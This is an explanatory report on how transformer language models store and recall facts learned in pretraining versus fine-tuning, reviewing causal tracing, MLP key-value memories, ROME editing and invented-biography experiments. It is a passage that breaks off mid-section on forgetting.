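# Where language models store facts learned in fine-tuning, compared with facts from pretraining

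## How a transformer recalls a fact from pretraining

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of its training, the network processes a very large corpus in batches. After each batch, a training algorithm adjusts the network's weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output) to improve its predictions. Most of what a model can state about the world comes from this stage, for example that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Later training on far less text can add facts about a product launched last month or, in most laboratory studies, about a person the researchers made up. A *pretrained fact* is one the model learned in pretraining, and a *fine-tuned fact* is one it learned afterward.

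Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside neural networks, are investigating whether a model stores fine-tuned facts in the same parts of the network as pretrained ones and retrieves them in the same way. The answer matters to anyone who wants to correct or delete a fact, or to check what a model has learned from new training data. Most of the experiments use invented facts and open models with fewer than ten billion weights, and few test both kinds of fact in the same model with the same method. Researchers have studied pretrained facts for longer, and the comparison has to start from the standard account of how a model recalls them.

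### The parts of the network

A transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each token's position in the sequence, the network keeps a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama 2-7B, a widely studied open model). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in Llama 2-7B and 48 in the older GPT-2 XL. At each position, a layer computes an update and adds it to the vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the final layer, the network turns the vector at the prompt's final token, the *last position*, into a probability for every token that could come next.

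Two components compute the updates. Attention heads move information between positions: a head working at one position gives a weight to each position up to and including its own, and brings in a mixture of their vectors in those proportions. In an ordinary left-to-right model a head never reaches forward, so the vector at "Needle" cannot contain anything about the words that follow. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward part) works on one position at a time and sees only the vector there. For a given position, with *h* for the residual stream, *a* for what the heads add and *m* for what the MLP adds, layer *l* computes

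*h*(*l*) = *h*(*l* − 1) + *a*(*l*) + *m*(*l*).

After pretraining, a model can be trained further in two ways. Continued pretraining still trains it to predict the next token of plain documents, but on new documents. Fine-tuning, in the narrower sense, uses a smaller and more selected dataset, often questions with their answers. Either can update every weight, which is called full fine-tuning, or use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weight matrices and trains a pair of thin matrices for each chosen one. The network adds the product of each pair to the original matrix. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a LoRA pair of rank 16 for that matrix has 131,072, less than one per cent as many. The choice of method limits where a new fact can be stored, because only the weights being trained can change.

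### The MLP as a lookup table

An MLP multiplies the incoming vector by one matrix, applies a simple function that suppresses negative results, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) pointed out that this is almost exactly the arithmetic of a key-value memory. Each row of the first matrix acts as a key. The better the key matches the incoming vector, the larger the coefficient that scales its value, a vector from the second matrix. The MLP's output is the sum of the scaled values. A key and its value together make up a neuron.

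*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) explains the operation with the words "Michael Jordan plays". A toy version with five numbers per vector and two neurons is small enough to check by hand. The vector represents the token "Jordan" after an attention head has brought over the information that "Michael" came before it.

| | Michael | Jordan | Jackson | basketball | music |
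|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector at "Jordan" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Key of neuron A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Value of neuron A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Key of neuron B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Value of neuron B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

A neuron's coefficient is calculated by multiplying its key with the vector entry by entry, adding the products, subtracting a threshold of 1 and setting any negative result to zero. Neuron A gets 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and neuron B gets 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The output is one times A's value, (0, 0, 0, 3, 0), so the residual stream at "Jordan" becomes (1, 1, 0, 3, 0). It now contains basketball, which the prompt didn't mention. With "Jordan" alone, as in a sentence about the country, A gets 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 and the MLP adds nothing. Changing the 3 in A's value would change the fact without changing which name activates A, and rank-one editing builds on this idea.

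Real models represent far more properties than they have neurons, and they spread each property over many neurons. Beckmann notes that the lookup still works, because the matrix still maps one direction in the vector space to another. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) accordingly treats the whole second matrix as one associative memory rather than a set of separate entries. Calling this a lookup is also an interpretation. Beckmann concedes that any matrix multiplication can be read as either recalling stored material or combining inputs, with the same numerical result, so the claim that MLPs supply facts needs evidence from interventions.

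### From the name to the answer

GPT-2 XL completes the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Before the network can look up the monument, it has to combine the words of its name, because the vector at "Needle" initially contains no information about "Space". Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied the same problem within single words. They split words that Llama 2-7B normally reads as one token ("poor" into "po" and "or") and measured how closely the vector at the final fragment came to resemble the vector for the intact word. They then paired split words that had the same final fragment, one that the model reassembled well and one that it did not, and copied internal results from the good case into the bad one. Copying the attention output of the second layer closed 53% of the gap between the two cases. When the pairs shared the first fragment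 instead, copying the attention output closed only 1%, while copying the same layer's MLP output closed 53%. So attention brings in information about the earlier fragment, and the MLP combines it with the final one. The same pattern appeared in twelve models, over one to ten layers depending on how the model encodes position. The method only works for words that also exist as a single token, which excludes names like "Space Needle", but *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) places the joining of first and last names in the same early stage.

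In the next step, *enrichment*, MLPs add facts about the named thing to the residual stream at the last token of its name. Meng and colleagues found the first strong evidence for this with a procedure they called causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL three times on each of 1,000 factual statements. In the first run, they left the input unchanged and saved every internal vector. In the second, they added random noise to the input vectors of the name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. In the third, they repeated the noisy run but restored the saved vector at a single position and layer. If restoring that one vector brings the right answer back despite the noise, the information needed for the answer must pass through it.

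Restoring vectors had a marked effect in two places. One was the last position in the top layers, as expected, since the answer has to appear there. The other was the last token of the name, in the middle of the network, where restoring the vector at layer 15 alone regained 8.7 points. Restoring only the MLPs' contribution there regained up to 6.6 points, and restoring only the attention contribution regained 1.6. In a further test, Meng and colleagues restored a vector while holding the MLPs at that position in their noisy state. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers mostly kept it, as expected if the MLPs in between look up the fact. They concluded that middle-layer MLPs recall properties of the subject at the last token of its name and that attention in the high layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that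 any one of the middle MLP layers could store any given fact equally well. If that is right, the architecture does not require a fine-tuned fact to be stored where pretraining would have stored it.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how information moves between positions during recall. They used attention knockout, which blocks attention from one position to another across a band of adjacent layers. They tested GPT-2 XL and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J on about 1,200 queries each, all of which the models answered correctly. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject's name in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the remaining words, which express the relation ("is in downtown"), cut it by 35% to 45%. This second effect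 occurred at earlier layers, so the last position receives information about the relation before information about the subject.

Geva and colleagues then examined what the vector at the end of the name contains by the time the model uses it. They converted the vector into a ranking of vocabulary tokens, using the operation that the model applies at its top layer, and counted how many of the top 50 tokens occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For "Iron Man" the list included Marvel, Ultron, armor and Stark. The share of tokens that occur in those passages rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Switching off the early MLPs at that position, ten layers at a time, reduced this share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%. They acknowledge that the conversion is only approximate in low layers, but that can't explain such a large effect from switching off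 the MLPs. The early MLPs therefore supply facts too, not just the middle ones that causal tracing had picked out.

An enriched vector holds many facts, but only one answers the prompt. In 68.2% of the queries to GPT-2 XL, Geva and colleagues found at least one layer where the attention update to the last position had the final answer as its top token. They call this extraction. The attention heads do more than copy, because they bring the answer to the top from an average rank of about 1,000 in the vector at the name. For 30.2% of these extractions in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of at least one head mapped the name's tokens to the answer. Some of the factual association is therefore stored in the heads and not in any MLP, a finding that summaries of this work often omit. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) analysed the last position further and found that several weak contributions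 add up there. Some heads extract properties of the subject whether or not they are relevant to the prompt, others promote answers that fit the relation, and a mixed type does both.

MLPs also contribute at the last position, where an MLP update had the answer as its top token in 31.3% of the queries. Most prompts name the subject before the relation, so later layers could look up the combination of the two at the end of the prompt. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) describes this route as part of the established picture, with deeper attention and MLP components linking subject and relation to the answer. This report calls retrieval at the last position, shortly before the answer, *late recall*. Researchers have mostly considered it the minor path for pretrained facts.

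### What newer models have changed

For some years, this account rested largely on GPT-2 XL (2019) and GPT-J (2021). Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tests on 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. In most GPT and LLaMA models, the early MLPs again mattered most. In the Qwen models, and in the DeepSeek models derived from them, restoring the early attention outputs also had a large effect, in some cases larger than restoring the MLPs. In a second test, the researchers restored a vector but kept either the attention or the MLPs in their noisy state at the most influential layers. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, keeping the attention noisy removed 8.25% of the restored effect, while keeping the MLPs noisy removed 83.55%, which resembles the usual GPT result. Zeroing whole components, however, again indicated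 that attention was important.

Choe and colleagues favor attention because information can flow around a severed attention layer, and they conclude that Qwen models store many of their facts in early attention. The evidence does not fully support this conclusion. Early attention also assembles the subject's name, so zeroing it may prevent the model from identifying the subject without removing the fact. The difference between model families is also inconsistent, since LLaMA-3.2-3B behaved like a Qwen model in the zeroing test.

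Another result from the Qwen family supports a role for the MLPs. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched Qwen2.5-7B for single MLP neurons that respond consistently to one entity, whatever the prompt asks about it. For 99% of 200 well-known entities, the best candidate was in the first six layers. Reversing the sign of the Barack Obama candidate's activation and amplifying it reduced the model's recall of facts about him to about 12% of its normal level, but didn't affect its recall of facts about Donald Trump. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a similar test. The researchers also replaced the name in a question with "X" and activated the entity's neuron there. The first token of the right answer was then among the model's top five predictions in 63.3% of cases, compared with 1.8% when they used another entity's neuron. The 63.3% figure slightly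 overstates how well the method works, because they chose the activation strength separately for each entity and counted only questions that the model could answer with the name present.

Such a neuron works like the key in the toy example, giving access to facts stored elsewhere. Related names can share a neuron. Madrid and Atlético de Madrid share one, and so do Troy and Helen of Troy. The other model families showed the effect more weakly. The instruction-tuned version of the same model, which was trained further to follow requests, kept nearly the same neurons for the same entities. Later training can evidently leave these neurons in place, though we can't tell from this whether a new fact about Obama would be accessed through his neuron.

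Vision-language models provide another way to test the role of early MLPs. Many of these models are existing text models with an image encoder attached. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar et al., 2025) tested 14 of them on factual questions, with the subject either shown in a picture or given in words. In 11 of the 14, recall was worse from pictures, even though the researchers had excluded every case in which the model failed to recognise what the picture showed. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 19% of the questions correctly from pictures, while its original text model answered 30% correctly from names.

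Venhoff and colleagues propose that the vision models fail because they identify the subject too late. In the LLaVA models, the identity of the pictured thing becomes readable only in the middle to late layers, after the vector has passed the MLPs that would have enriched it. To test this, they took questions that the text model answered and the vision model missed, recorded the text model's early MLP outputs at the name, and inserted them into the vision model. This repaired 35% of the failures, compared with 16% when they inserted the same outputs at random positions. Early MLP outputs therefore carry facts that the later layers can use, although about two thirds of the failures remained. The case also shows that a vision model can recognise a subject and still miss a question that its underlying text model answers.

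Models that do not read from left to right depart from the account more sharply. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) studied models that fill in blanks anywhere in a text, so attention can reach in both directions. In LLaDA-8B, the first attention layer carries the wording of the relation to the position of the name, and MLPs in the next eight layers look up the combination of name and relation. Restoring that attention layer alone recovered 24% of the effect of the missing name, restoring the eight MLPs alone recovered 78%, and restoring both recovered 94%. In a left-to-right model, attention at the name cannot reach the words that come after it, so enrichment there gathers general facts about the subject and leaves the selection to the last position. The order of steps in the standard account therefore depends partly on the direction of reading.

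*Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) traced 100 entities and again found that disabling MLPs did more damage than disabling attention. But the idea of one decisive site has weakened. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs*, which followed the complete paths by which facts reach the name, found the process redundant and spread across layers that need not be adjacent. A model may hold backup copies of a pretrained fact, which a method that removes one component at a time will miss.

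### Three questions in one

Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "stored" when asking three different questions. The first is which of the network's weights, which persist when the model is idle, would have to change for it to stop answering "Seattle". The second is which of the vectors computed while the model processes the prompt contain "Seattle" in recoverable form. These vectors exist only during the run. The third is where readout happens, meaning the position and depth at which the network converts this information into the answer. For a fact that follows the standard account, the weights are mainly those of early and middle MLPs, the vector is the one at "Needle", and the readout happens at "downtown". A fine-tuned fact could match the standard account on one of these questions and differ on the others.

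A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property off a model's internal vectors. Venhoff and colleagues trained one for each layer of the LLaVA models to find where the pictured object becomes recognisable. Accuracy was poor in the early layers and then rose steeply. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. In the LLaVA models, the information appeared in layers too late for it to be of much use.

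Activation patching replaces an internal vector in one run with the vector from another run or layer, and causal tracing is the version that corrupts the original run with noise, as *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) explains. Patching from a normal run into a corrupted one tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer, while patching from the corrupted run into the normal one tests whether it is necessary. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) stresses that the two tests are not symmetric. If a model has two working copies of a fact, restoring either copy brings back the answer and removing either one does no harm, so the first test identifies both copies as important and the second identifies neither.

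The results also depend on how many layers are patched at once. Guo and colleagues first restored ten adjacent layers at a time and saw an early and a late peak. The late peak disappeared when they restored single layers, so they attributed that peak to the sum of many small redundant contributions.

Ablation removes a component or a connection and measures how the output changes; attention knockout is an example. It tests whether the component is necessary, and the usual mistake is to assume that a component that influences the answer also stores the fact. In 2022, Dai and colleagues identified "knowledge neurons" by estimating how strongly each neuron influences the answer. *Darkness Visible* (2026) repeated the procedure on 20 prompts and found largely the same neurons every time, whether the answer was Paris or Jupiter. Zeroing the top 20 neurons made the right answer 8 percentage points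 *more* likely. This is weak evidence against a whole line of research, because it covers only 20 prompts and a single layer, but neurons that store separate facts should differ from fact to fact.

These methods intervene on vectors, so any conclusion about the weights is an inference. Testing the weights directly means changing them, as rank-one editing does, or moving them from one model to another, as weight grafting does. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (Dankers and Titov, 2024) measured how much the choice of method matters. The study fine-tuned small 12-layer models on classification tasks in which 15% of the training labels were wrong, so the models had to memorise the errors. In a control experiment, the noisy task could alter only two chosen layers. Swapping layers with those of a model that had seen only correct labels, or resetting and retraining layers, identified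 the chosen layers almost every time. Probing ranked one of the chosen layers first in just over 60% of cases, as did a method based on gradients (the adjustments that training would make to each weight). The experiment gives swapping and retraining an advantage, because they work layer by layer and the memorisation was also confined to particular layers.

When Dankers and Titov fine-tuned all 12 layers, the wrong labels that the models memorised were spread across most of the network. For most combinations of model and task, altering any single layer undid less than 15% of the memorisation. In the two tasks they studied most closely, undoing all of it required altering seven to ten layers. Wrong labels are not facts about the world, but the models did learn them in fine-tuning.

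## What editing a fact reveals about where it is stored

After causal tracing, Meng and colleagues tested the weights. They reasoned that if a middle MLP works as an associative memory, changing one entry should change one fact. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), edits the second matrix of a single MLP so that GPT-2 XL outputs, for example, that the Space Needle is in Paris. They took its success as evidence that middle MLPs had stored the original fact.

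### Writing one association into one MLP

ROME first computes a key, the pattern of neuron activations that the chosen MLP produces for the subject. For the subject "Space Needle", Meng and colleagues run the model on short random texts that end in that name, record the activations between the MLP's two matrices at the name's last token, and average them into one vector, *k*.

Next, the method finds the value, *v*, the MLP output that makes the model complete the prompt with "Paris". It keeps the weights fixed at this stage and uses gradient descent to adjust the MLP's output vector at that token directly. A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that the model still describes the monument as a tower.

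The last step changes the matrix *W* so that *k* produces *v*:

*W*′ = *W* + *Λ*(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ, where *Λ* = (*v* − *Wk*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*).

Here *v* − *Wk* is the difference between the desired output and the current one. The matrix *C* = *KK*ᵀ, where the columns of *K* are the keys already in use, describes how those keys overlap. Multiplying *k* by the inverse of *C* steers the update away from whatever *k* shares with other keys. The added term is one column times one row, so it has rank one.

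Suppose the MLP has two neurons, and its output has one entry for Seattle and one for Paris. The key for the Space Needle is (1, 0), and the key for Pike Place Market, also in Seattle, is (1, 1). A matrix *W* with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) maps both keys to (1, 0), which means Seattle. An edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris sets *v* = (0, 1).

- *C* has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). So *C*⁻¹*k* = (1, −1).
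- The gap is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). The divisor is 1 × 1 + (−1) × 0 = 1, so *Λ* = (−1, 1).
- The column (−1, 1) times the row (1, −1) gives a matrix with rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Adding it to *W* gives *W*′, with rows (0, 1) and (1, −1).

| Key | Output before | Output after the edit | Output if the edit ignores *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle (1, 0) | (1, 0), Seattle | (0, 1), Paris | (0, 1), Paris |
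| Pike Place Market (1, 1) | (1, 0), Seattle | (1, 0), Seattle | (0, 1), Paris |

Without the correction for overlap, changing the tower's stored location to Paris would have changed the market's to Paris too. A real MLP handles far more keys than it has neurons, so an edit can limit such interference but can't rule it out.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset they built from false statements of this type. After edits to layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 100% of 7,500 cases, and in 96.4% of cases when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects that the edit should have left alone, the right answer stayed ahead in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% in the unedited model. Fine-tuning a single MLP matrix on the same statements also inserted the new answer every time, but the right answer for similar subjects stayed ahead in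 only 40.4% of cases.

### From a successful edit to a storage site

The argument that the weights of the middle MLPs store a fact rests on three results. Causal tracing indicates that the outputs of these MLPs at the subject's name carry the fact. Rewriting one of the MLPs changes the fact, and the change extends to paraphrases. Edits also generalise best, on average, in the layers where tracing effects peak.

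Meng and colleagues supported each of these premises with experiments. They also tested whether attention stores the fact by fine-tuning the attention matrices of layer 33. The altered model put the Eiffel Tower in Rome when given the training prompt, but described it as a symbol of France when asked what it was.

The conclusion also assumes that an edit succeeds at a layer because the layer holds the old fact, which these experiments did not test. Meng and colleagues compared layers only after averaging over many facts. If the location of the individual fact matters, a fact traced to layer 18 should be easier to edit at that layer than a fact traced to layer 3. Their own conjecture that any middle MLP could store any fact fits poorly with this assumption.

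### Editing where the fact is not

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared tracing and editing results for individual facts. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly and traced each one through the model's 28 layers, restoring the outputs of five adjacent MLPs at a time. They then edited each fact at nine layers, from the first to the last, and scored each edit by the fraction of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that it achieved.

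Editors usually intervene in layers 4 to 9 of GPT-J, but tracing located many of the facts in other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. The edits still worked, and ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. At layer 6, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly *harder* to edit (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

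Hase and colleagues then asked how much of the variation in edit success the choice of layer alone explains, and how much more the tracing effect explains. They included three other editing methods: MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads its update over several layers, and fine-tuning of either one MLP layer or five adjacent ones, with a limit on how much each weight could change.

| Method | Variation explained by layer | By layer and tracing effect |
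|---|---|---|
| ROME, one layer | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| MEMIT, five layers | 67.7% | 67.8% |
| Fine-tuning, one layer | 75.6% | 75.8% |
| Fine-tuning, five layers | 77.5% | 77.7% |

The ROME row is weaker evidence than it looks, because scores exceed 96% at every layer but the last. Most of the variation must therefore come from the last layer, which leaves little for tracing to explain. The fine-tuning rows are stronger evidence, because the choice of layer leaves almost a quarter of their variation unexplained and the tracing effect accounts for only 0.2 percentage points of that.

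Knowing where a fact is stored might matter more for deleting it than for inserting a new answer, so Hase and colleagues also trained the model to stop giving the right answer. For that task, tracing added at most 0.3 points. It added the most, up to 3.2 points, in a task they designed to resemble causal tracing, in which fine-tuning had to produce the right answer despite noise in the subject's name. The results held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, and for 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. The last check matters because a fact spread across the whole network would be present wherever they edited.

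Causal tracing may still be right about the vectors. Hase and colleagues credit it with revealing the role of the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. To explain the mismatch, they hypothesize that information accumulates over the layers and that a strong edit in one layer can override what the others contribute: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find this surprising because later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones, and they cite Zhao and colleagues (2021) to show that swapping layers arbitrarily causes damage. Meng and colleagues had cited the same work for the opposite point, that layers can change places with little effect.

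The averages in the two studies are compatible. Some layers may be good places to edit any fact. A middle layer, for instance, comes after the network has assembled the subject's name and before attention has carried much information to the end of the prompt, so it would be a convenient place to insert any fact about the subject, including one the model had stored elsewhere.

### How an unused pathway can carry an edit

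*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) offers a mechanism for such edits. Its toy network has three hidden units, which take the values 1, 0 and 1 when the input is 1. The output is zero times the first unit, plus two times the second, plus one times the third, which makes 1. The network copies its input using only the third unit, because the first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second would have an effect but is always zero.

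On an input of 3, the network's units are 3, 0 and 3. Suppose we copy only the component along the direction that combines the first two units equally from this run into the first run. The first run's units become 2, 1 and 1, and its output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3. The output now matches the run on 3, even though the third unit, which normally carries the signal, still has its old value. The output changed because variation in the first unit, which is disconnected from the output, activated the second unit, which is normally dormant.

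This is possible in MLPs because their second matrix maps many directions of neuron activity to zero. In GPT-2 XL, the researchers closely imitated ROME edits in layers 20 to 35 by intervening along a single direction. When they removed the part of that direction that the second matrix maps to zero, the intervention's score fell from near ROME's level to below 0.1%. They expect edits to work in most MLPs that lie between a component that writes information about the subject and a later one that reads it, whether or not those MLPs help recall the fact.

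An edit can legitimately create a new pathway, since its purpose is to change the model, but it is a mistake to treat that pathway as the original one. The same reasoning suggests that an edit may override the original fact without changing the weights that store it, though these experiments mainly measured whether the new answer appeared.

### Optimal edits at random places

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tested whether a very small edit that works extremely well has to be in the right place. The experiment examined truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned version of Llama-7B with 1,024 attention heads, using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Following an earlier method, Wang and Veitch used probes to select the 16 heads whose outputs best separated true from false answers. Adding a fixed vector at those heads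 made the model's answers more truthful, while doing the same at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. By the usual standard, this result meant that the probes had located truthfulness.

Wang and Veitch then replaced the fixed vector with the best edit they could find. They trained rank-one LoRA updates, restricted to the chosen heads, to favour true answers over false ones. At the 16 selected heads, this worked about as well as training that could adjust the attention output in every layer. It often worked just as well at sets of 16 random heads, including the sets that had failed before. They also edited 24 heads one at a time. Five of these single-head edits worked as well as the unrestricted training, and the probes had ranked none of those five heads highly.

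The first comparison was misleading because the probes and the fixed vectors came from the same activations, so a head with a clear signal also received a better edit. Truthfulness is a general tendency rather than a single fact, and the selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores. Even so, the experiment shows that we can't assume an edit found a special location just because it is small and highly effective. The experiment is also directly relevant to fine-tuning because its edits were made by LoRA training.

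### Replies and newer models

The main reply to these studies is that their test is too easy. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes components that look a fact up from components that later extract it for the answer. The paper's hypothesis is that edits are most robust at the lookup stage. If an edit blocks only the extraction, the fact remains in the residual stream, and someone could extract it another way. Location could then affect whether an edit survives attack, even if it hardly affects whether the new answer appears. Hase and colleagues' main score can't test this because it measures only the new answer's probability.

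A second problem is that researchers seldom know where a fact is actually stored. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that checking one localisation method against another only measures how well the two agree. It instead chooses which weights will store some information before the model sees the data, so that a method can be scored against a known answer. Dankers and Titov's control experiment followed the same principle by letting the noisy task alter only two layers.

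Tests on newer models have moved from single edits to ordinary fine-tuning. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights of Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B on tasks such as arithmetic and sentiment classification. During training, they repeatedly identified which weight matrices, and which connections between them, mattered for the task. The important connections shifted, sometimes drastically, even for a task that the model already performed with over 85% accuracy. The parts that mattered in the original model were therefore a poor guide to those that mattered after training.

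The shifts were much larger in attention than in the MLPs, which stayed relatively stable. Chen and colleagues associate MLPs with knowledge and suspect that this stability is why localisation seems to help in editing and unlearning. If they are right, fine-tuned facts might well be stored in the same MLPs as pretrained ones. But the tasks in their main comparison taught skills rather than facts, and a matrix can stay just as important while training changes what it stores.

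### Who chooses the weights

A successful edit shows where someone can write a fine-tuned fact, but not where the model stored the old fact or where ordinary fine-tuning would put a new one. ROME places its update in layer 18 because the researchers chose that layer, so finding the fact there afterwards confirms only that the edit took place.

Even gradient descent, when restricted to one layer, gives little evidence of where it would store a fact if it could change every layer. For their fine-tuning baseline, Meng and colleagues compared layers on 50 facts and chose layer 1 in GPT-2 XL and layer 21 in GPT-J, whereas ROME edits layer 18 in GPT-2 XL and layer 6 in GPT-J. They chose the baseline layers by how well the edited model did on their tests.

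LoRA has the same problem, though less obviously. If researchers attach its matrices only to the attention weights and then find the new fact there, the result may only reflect where they put the matrices. The restriction can also affect how the model can use the fact, because that depends partly on which layer stores it. Full fine-tuning lets the training algorithm choose which weights to change. To learn where a fact from fine-tuning normally goes, researchers therefore have to train without such restrictions and then test which of the changed weights the fact depends on.

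## Invented biographies: the same kind of fact learned early and late

In an ordinary model, pretrained and fine-tuned facts differ in more than when the model learns them. Pretraining data describes a famous monument in many kinds of text, while fine-tuning data may repeat a few similar sentences about an obscure person. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, removed most of these differences. They trained a small model from scratch on biographies of invented people, then fine-tuned it on biographies of other invented people, generated in the same way.

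### Measuring what a model knows about a person

The dataset, which adapts Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiments, gives each person a unique three-part name and six random attributes: date of birth, birthplace, university, major, employer and current city. A biography has one sentence per attribute, in random order, such as "James Frida Zhu holds a degree in Statistics." The name and the type of attribute always come before the answer, so the model can predict "Statistics" reliably only if it has learned that fact about Zhu. Each attribute has 25 phrasings. For each person, Zucchet and colleagues trained the model on 20 phrasings and tested it on the other five, so repeating a memorised sentence would not help. Their standard model had eight layers and 44 million weights, not counting the token embeddings, and was trained on biographies of 64,000 people.

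Their main measure was the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. A model that has learned the list of 100 possible majors but nothing about Zhu gives each major a probability of 1/100, for a loss of ln 100, or about 4.6. The average loss can fall below this no-knowledge level only if the model has learned something about individual people. A loss above it means that the model confidently predicts wrong answers.

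### The recall circuit forms before the facts

Pretraining went through three phases. Very early, the model learned general statistics, such as which cities occur as birthplaces, and its loss fell to the no-knowledge level. The loss then stayed there for a long plateau, whose length grew almost in proportion to the number of people. The model learned who was born where only after the plateau. The same phases appeared in models of up to 400 million weights, and in a model that used a recurrent mechanism instead of attention.

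The attention heads kept changing during the plateau, and Zucchet and colleagues think this explains why the plateau exists. When a model predicts a wrong answer, training sends a correction backward from that position along the connections that carried information forward. If the position before the answer attends mostly to "holds a degree in", most of the correction goes there, and training hardly adjusts how the MLPs respond to Zhu's name. Once that position attends to the name, the correction from each error improves the lookup.

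To test this explanation, the researchers saved copies of a reference model during its training. They then trained a new model from the same initial weights but made it use the attention patterns of one saved copy. At every layer, the copy determined how much each position attended to the earlier ones, and the new model learned everything else. The new model learned faster when the copy came from later in the plateau, and it had no plateau of its own when the copy came from after the plateau ended. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model. At that stage, the heads attended mainly to the words that identify the attribute, which help the model guess a plausible city but don't identify the person.

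The recall circuit, the set of components that work together to retrieve facts, is therefore already complete when fine-tuning begins. It was also complete when the model learned the pretrained facts, because the model learned nothing lasting about individuals until the plateau ended. If the circuit works for any name, ordinary training on a new person should update the same MLPs. In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model on one group of people after another, and it learned successive groups more and more easily until the falling learning rate slowed it down. The difference in fine-tuning is that the MLPs already encode facts about thousands of other people.

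### Fine-tuning on new people

Before fine-tuning, the model's loss on unfamiliar people was above the no-knowledge level. It predicted specific birthplaces and employers for them, though less confidently than for people it knew. The model had become overconfident in this way during pretraining, when it began to learn facts about individuals, and fine-tuning had to overcome this.

When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned the model on new people, its performance on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, when it had still learned almost nothing about the new ones. It learned the new facts later and more slowly. Adding more new people made the collapse worse. The loss on old people rose close to the no-knowledge level, but the model still answered some questions about them correctly. Replay, which means mixing old biographies into the fine-tuning data, reduced the lasting damage and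 helped the model regain lost facts, but performance on old people still dropped early on.

Further training did not cause the same collapse when the names were familiar. In one experiment, the researchers pretrained a model on biographies of 128,000 people, 8,000 of whom appeared eight times as often as the rest. The model answered about half of the questions on the 120,000 rarer people correctly. Fine-tuning on those people raised its accuracy to nearly 70%, with no sudden loss. This suggests that the collapse is caused by unfamiliar names. But the model had already seen these facts in pretraining, so the experiment does not show what happens when a model learns a new attribute of a familiar person.

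### How new facts disturb old ones

Zucchet and colleagues found that the model's attention to names and to the surrounding words hardly changed during fine-tuning. This is evidence against one possible explanation of the collapse, that the new names disrupted attention and the model no longer retrieved facts from the right position. To test whether an MLP alone could produce the collapse, they trained a single MLP with 256 neurons on 8,192 random key-value pairs, with 30 possible values, and then fine-tuned it on new pairs. It showed the same early collapse, slow learning and partial benefit from replay. They concluded that fine-tuned facts mostly enter the same feed-forward memories as pretrained ones and corrupt them.

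Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, offer a mathematical account of why old facts can suffer before the model has learned the new ones. In their simplified memory, the key for fact *i* is

*k*ᵢ = √*α* *μ* + √(1 − *α*) *e*ᵢ,

where *μ* is a direction that all keys have in common and *e*ᵢ is specific to the fact. Any two keys overlap by about *α*. A correction to one new fact therefore also shifts the internal vectors of all other facts, in proportion to *α*.

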